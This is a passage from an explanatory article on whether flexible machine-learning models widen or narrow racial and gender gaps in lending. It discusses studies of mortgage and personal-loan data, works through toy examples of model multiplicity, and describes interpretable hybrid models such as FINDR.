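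The gap between the forest's miss rates for high-earning women and men was much wider among managers than in other jobs. It missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men in managerial jobs, compared with 54% and 46% in all other jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, the remedy is more detailed job categories rather than a different model. All of these results treat the labels as correct, because the paper does not address historical bias in labels.

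### Who gained from better mortgage predictions?

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default using data on about 10 million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. When they replaced logistic regression with a random forest, predicted risk fell for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, compared with about 50% of black and Hispanic borrowers.

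These percentages count everyone whose predicted risk fell, even slightly, so they don't directly measure the effects on lending. To estimate those effects, the researchers put the predictions into an economic model of competing lenders. In that model, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates, both between racial groups and within them, but it also enabled some people from disadvantaged groups to get a mortgage.

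A more accurate model can favour a group that was already ahead without using data on group membership. Suppose a lender knows only whether an applicant's income is low, middle or high. At each income level, groups A and B repay at the same rate.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Share of group B | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Repayment rate, both groups | 60% | 90% | 90% |
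| Logistic regression's prediction | 64% | 84% | 94% |
| Flexible model's prediction | 60% | 90% | 90% |

The logistic regression treats income as a number that rises by one at each level, so it has to add the same amount to the log-odds at each step. The real repayment rate rises and then levels off. The flexible model's predictions are correct at every level, so switching to it raises the predicted repayment rate for people with middle incomes, who make up 60% of group A but 20% of group B, and lowers it for everyone else.

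The average predicted repayment rates change from 82% for A and 80% for B to 84% and 78%. The gap triples, but the wider gap is the correct one, because it matches the recorded rates. Logistic regression had hidden part of a real difference. (A scorecard with separate points for each income level would find it too, since the problem is a curve in a single feature.)

Comparing the two kinds of mortgage model therefore doesn't measure amplification, which requires comparing predictions with the labels. A flexible model can widen the gap between groups relative to logistic regression while bringing predictions closer to actual outcomes.

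### Did the forest work out borrowers' race?

A less innocent explanation is that the forest inferred race from other features, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. A flexible model can do this where a linear one can't. Suppose the labels for the same applicants are now approvals by prejudiced staff, who approved 62% of group A and 38% of group B regardless of income.

Group A is concentrated at middle incomes, so the approval rate is 56% there and 46% at both low and high incomes. Logistic regression can't represent a rise followed by an equal fall, so it gives income a weight of zero and predicts 50% for everybody. The flexible model learns the pattern, and its average predictions are 52% for A and 48% for B. With a cut-off of 50%, it approves 60% of A and 20% of B. In this example, the linear model's rigidity protects group B.

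In an article for VoxEU, Fuster and colleagues describe a two-step test they used to separate the two explanations. They first added race to the logistic regression. If the random forest's advantage came from inferring race, this should produce much the same changes. They then kept race in the model and switched to a random forest, so any further changes had to come from greater flexibility. They attribute the wider disparities in interest rates primarily to this second step.

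The split isn't exact, because a forest with race as an input can fit a different pattern for each racial group, and the test counts that as flexibility. The data also cover only mortgages that lenders granted, so they can't show how well either model would perform on the people lenders turned away.

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, provides further evidence that flexible models don't fully recover group membership. It analyzes 79,251 personal loans from an online lending platform whose model doesn't use race or gender. The platform earned an annual return of 7.7% on loans to black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women.

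The researchers could not see the platform's risk scores, so they trained their own boosted trees on the same features. Their model underestimated the risk of black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Adding race and gender, which the lender had inferred mainly from names, corrected both errors. This would not have happened if the other features had fully revealed race and gender. Leaving them out favoured black borrowers and disadvantaged women, much as leaving out the group could help or harm group B at the two-district bank. Coots and colleagues note that including race and gender would break fair lending law.

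### When the problem is the credit file

Lenders often have poorer information about some groups than about others. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In both groups, half of the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 50% chance. Group A's credit files show which half each applicant belongs to, so the bank approves the half with a 90% chance. Group B's files are nearly empty, so the bank's best estimate for each applicant in B is 70%, and it rejects them all.

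Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found a milder version of this in the American mortgage market. They linked the credit reports of 50 million people to property records and marketing data. They looked at whether rejected mortgage applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

Blattner and Nelson judged a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants. They then tested whether a better model would close this gap. They trained separate models for each group and, in another test, gave some groups' records more weight. Neither change narrowed the gap much, whether they used logistic regression or machine learning models with hundreds of features.

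The contents of the files mattered more. Differences such as fewer past loans, shorter histories and earlier defaults accounted for about half of the gap in predictive power. Most of the rest came from files without any record of default. Blattner and Nelson attribute this portion of the gap partly to differences in how lenders report defaults and partly to default being harder to predict in some groups.

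They also built an economic model of a mortgage lender to estimate the effect of better information. In that model, the random error in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the disparity in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional minority applicants approved would be people whom lenders currently refuse even though lending to them would be worthwhile.

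This simulation estimates the effect of equal precision but doesn't explain how to obtain the missing information. Thin files also tend to stay thin because someone who can't get a loan has no repayments to report, which makes the next lender's estimate less certain. At the bank with credit histories, by contrast, an interaction term or a tree brought a large improvement because the useful information was already in the records. A lender can find out which situation it faces by training both kinds of model on the same data.

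### Tests that favour flexible models

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new financial technology, so it is more credible than a vendor's claims about its own product. FinRegLab trained logistic regressions and machine learning models on anonymised data from a national credit bureau and a data aggregator. Some models also used cash-flow data, which records money entering and leaving a person's bank account. FinRegLab then checked the predictions against repayment on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019.

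The machine learning model with both kinds of data predicted best overall and in every subgroup. It also had the highest approval rates overall and in most subgroups at most cut-offs, while approving relatively few people who went on to default. A machine learning model with credit bureau data alone generally came second. The effect on approvals varied with income and credit history and was particularly large for people with recent negative entries in their files.

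These findings are compatible with Blattner and Nelson's. A model can help every group without changing the gap between them. If approval rates rise from 60% to 70% in one group and from 40% to 50% in another, the difference stays at 20 points, while the disparate impact ratio improves from 0.67 to 0.71. The increase may matter more than the gap to an applicant who now gets a loan.

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, make the stronger claim that tree-based models combine accuracy and fairness better than logistic regression does. They trained four models on 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State in 2017 to predict whether lenders would deny each one. The models used 13 features, including income, loan amount and the minority share of the local population, but not race or credit score.

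The paper's fairness measure ranks applications by the size of the model's prediction error and compares how the errors accumulate in each racial group. The random forest scored best on this measure, but on four of the paper's five conventional measures it had the largest disparity and logistic regression had the smallest.

The paper reports the difference and the ratio between the two groups' predicted denial rates, which together determine both rates. The lenders' denial rates for each group can be calculated from the overall share of denials, which the paper reports before and after making the groups equal in size.

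| | Majority denied | Minority denied | Difference | Ratio of denial rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 17.0% | 31.3% | 14.3 points | 1.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5 points | 11.4 |
| Neural network | 2.7% | 6.6% | 3.9 points | 2.4 |
| Boosted trees | 4.0% | 11.0% | 7.1 points | 2.8 |
| Random forest | 30.2% | 50.9% | 20.7 points | 1.7 |

Logistic regression had a tiny difference in denial rates because it predicted denial for almost nobody. The forest predicted denial for about a third of applicants, well above the lenders' 18%. It was the only model for which Atif and Giudici report balanced class weights, which here count each denial about 4.4 times as heavily as an approval. This has roughly the same effect as lowering the cut-off for denial from 50% to 18%. Much of the contrast between the models therefore comes from how many applicants they deny. Compared with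 the lenders, the forest widened the difference in denial rates and slightly narrowed the ratio, while the other three models did the reverse.

The new fairness measure doesn't settle the question either. Balanced weights change the predicted probabilities and therefore the errors that the measure ranks. In a simulation with one group nine times the size of the other, Atif and Giudici deliberately worsened the predictions for the smaller group, and all four models got better fairness scores. They acknowledge this and recommend combining the measure with a statistical test. On the mortgage data, the test found unequal errors in every model. When they cut the majority group to the size of the minority and retrained the models, boosted trees had the best fairness score and the forest had the worst.

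Atif and Giudici infer from the test results that the disparity lies in the lending data and not in any particular algorithm. That may well be right, but the test set contained about 134,000 applications, enough for even a small difference to be statistically significant. A more informative comparison would set the models' cut-offs so that each model denied the same number of people.

They also describe a study of British credit data by Bono, Croxson and Giles (2021), which found that machine learning predicted better than traditional scorecards without systematically worsening fairness across groups. Together with FinRegLab's results, this makes it hard to argue that flexible models generally harm disadvantaged borrowers. None of these studies establishes that flexibility alone reliably narrows gaps.

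### What happens as neural networks grow?

Earlier research on image classifiers suggests that amplification does not always steadily rise or fall as models become more flexible. Hall and colleagues varied the depth and width of their networks and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Amplification was lowest at a medium level of flexibility and rose on either side.

They suggest a different cause for each side of the V. A small network can't learn complicated features, so it relies on whatever is easiest to detect. In their pictures that was group membership, since one group consisted of photographic negatives. A large network can recognise both the object and the group, and it may use the group to make its predictions more confident, because confidence reduces the training penalty. Amplification and overconfidence rose together among the larger networks, but the overall link was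 weak.

When the researchers made the group harder to recognise than the object, the networks reduced the bias in the data instead of amplifying it. Amplification was also weaker with very small and very large training sets than with medium-sized ones. With very few pictures, the networks probably failed to learn the link between group and label at all.

The most accurate setting did not always amplify bias the least. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that maximised accuracy. These experiments used artificial groups and image networks, so a bank can't use them to decide how large its model should be, but they are a reason to measure amplification at several levels of flexibility.

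In 2020, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues reported a related problem in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In one of their tasks, a model had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared against water. The models were logistic regressions on randomly generated features, and larger models used more features. Larger models were more accurate on average but less accurate on rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land, even though training gave those pictures extra weight. A model that is linear in its features can therefore be too flexible if it has enough of them.

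### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Many models can be equally accurate on the same data and still make different decisions, a situation researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose the two-district bank also records whether each applicant has a steady job. Of the applicants the old staff approved, 70% had a steady job, compared with 30% of those they refused. These shares are the same in both districts and both groups.

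An applicant's district and job predict the bank's old decision well when both favor approval or both favor rejection. District and job conflict for 42% of applicants, and the staff approved exactly half of that group, so any way of treating these applicants is equally accurate.

| Rule for approval | Approved, A and B | Gap | Agreement with old decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in North | 80% and 20% | 60 points | 70% |
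| Has a steady job | 54.8% and 45.2% | 9.6 points | 70% |
| Either of the two | 88.4% and 53.6% | 34.8 points | 70% |
| Both of the two | 46.4% and 11.6% | 34.8 points | 70% |

No rule based on these two features can match more than 70% of the old decisions. The bank can therefore follow the job instead of the district and reduce the gap from 60 points to below 10, without losing accuracy or changing the total number of approvals. That gap is also smaller than the 24 points in the records. Real alternatives are rarely equally accurate, but small differences in accuracy can come with much larger differences in the gap.

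Multiplicity matters in American lending law because a policy's legality can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a lender whose neutral policy falls more heavily on a protected group can defend it by showing a business necessity and the absence of such an alternative. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) listed two matters on which regulators could give clearer guidance: when and how lenders should search for less discriminatory alternatives, and which techniques for reducing bias they may use. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, which has probably reduced the pressure on lenders to search.

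All four rules in the table are linear, since each compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, so developers can search for alternatives among linear models too. With a fixed list of features and no penalty, logistic regression has only one best set of weights, whereas a forest or neural network can come out differently each time someone trains it. But a developer can get other linear models by changing the features, grouping values into bands, adding interactions, applying a penalty or accepting weights that fit slightly less well.

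Flexible models can treat a feature differently for different applicants, which widens the range of possible models. Whether that range includes a fairer one depends on the data. In Atif and Giudici's study, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.736 and a 7.1-point difference in denial rates between groups, while the neural network had an AUC of 0.730 and a 3.9-point difference. That looks like multiplicity, but the two models also denied different numbers of people.

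If a lender tests hundreds of models on one set of records and picks the one with the narrowest gap, part of that model's advantage is probably luck. The lender should check the gap again on applicants whose records it didn't use to choose the model.

### What readable weights are worth

A lender that replaces logistic regression with a more flexible model can no longer read its reasons directly from the model. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) explains that American lenders must tell a rejected applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. With logistic regression, the lender can simply list the features that lowered the score most.

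The weights also show what would have to change. If an applicant's current score is s, measured as log-odds, and the cut-off probability is t, then the increase needed in a feature with positive weight w is

(ln(t / (1 − t)) − s) / w

Suppose the cut-off is a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a log-odds score of 0 in logistic regression. Suppose also that the applicant's score is −0.4 and each additional 1,000 of yearly income adds 0.1. The applicant then needs 4,000 more if nothing else changes. With a flexible model, the amount needed can depend on all the applicant's other features, and extra income may help only up to a point.

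Fang and colleagues use this kind of calculation to measure fairness. They define effort as the smallest weighted change that would turn a refusal into an approval, and compare average effort across groups. They derive an exact expression for effort in logistic regression, but only local approximations for other models whose scores change smoothly. On mortgage data, rejected women needed more effort than rejected men even when the model met the standard fairness criteria. Penalizing unequal effort reduced the difference by more than half, with modest changes in the predictions.

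Readable weights also have limits. They show how a model uses a feature, but not why the feature predicts the outcome. At the bank whose staff judged people by group alone, the positive weight on North looks like a judgment about the district, but it comes from the staff's prejudice. With 90 correlated features, as in the data on American communities, an auditor can still see each weight but can't, by reading down the list, spot a proxy formed by several features together.

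People usually explain a flexible model's decisions after training, often by fitting a simpler model to its predictions. Medina-Olivares and colleagues object that such an explanation is not the rule used to make the decision. It can describe the model well in general and still be wrong about a particular applicant, who is entitled to the reasons.

### Adding a flexible part to a linear model

A generalised additive model is more flexible than logistic regression because it replaces each weight with a curve, so the log-odds become b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and so on. A lender can plot and read each curve. The curves would solve the problem with the three income levels. The model would not have approved the recent arrivals at the bank with credit histories, because their approval depended on an interaction between two features, which an additive model leaves out unless the developer adds it.

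The model that Medina-Olivares and colleagues propose, FINDR, goes further by adding a neural network to an ordinary logistic regression:

log-odds = (b + w·x) + d(z)

Here x holds the features with readable weights, and d(z) is the output of the network, which may use the same features or other information, such as text. Without a further rule, the split between the two parts would be arbitrary, because the network could represent any part of the linear effect and the weights would change to compensate.

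FINDR prevents this by removing the part of the network's internal features that a weighted sum of x can predict, so the network can add only what a weighted sum can't express. In the example with three income levels, the linear part would capture the general rise in repayment with income, and the network would raise the prediction for middle incomes and lower it for low and high incomes.

The developer can also add a fairness penalty during training that compares the full distributions of the two groups' scores, not just their averages or their approval rates at one cut-off. The penalty applies to the complete score, including the network's contribution, so that the network can't reintroduce a disparity that the linear part no longer has. Computing the penalty requires data on applicants' group membership.

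Medina-Olivares and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and eight public credit data sets. It behaved much like logistic regression when the true pattern was close to linear, and achieved much of the improvement in prediction that a neural network offers when curves and interactions mattered. This makes it useful for a lender that doesn't know in advance which case applies.

They also provide three checks on whether the weights still explain the model: how much of the variation in scores comes from the linear part, how often that part alone would give the same decision, and whether a small change in a feature moves the linear part and the full score in the same direction. These checks are necessary because separating the two parts doesn't keep the network's part small. If the network accounts for most of the variation in scores, the lender still has well-defined weights but can't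 honestly give them as the main reasons for a refusal.
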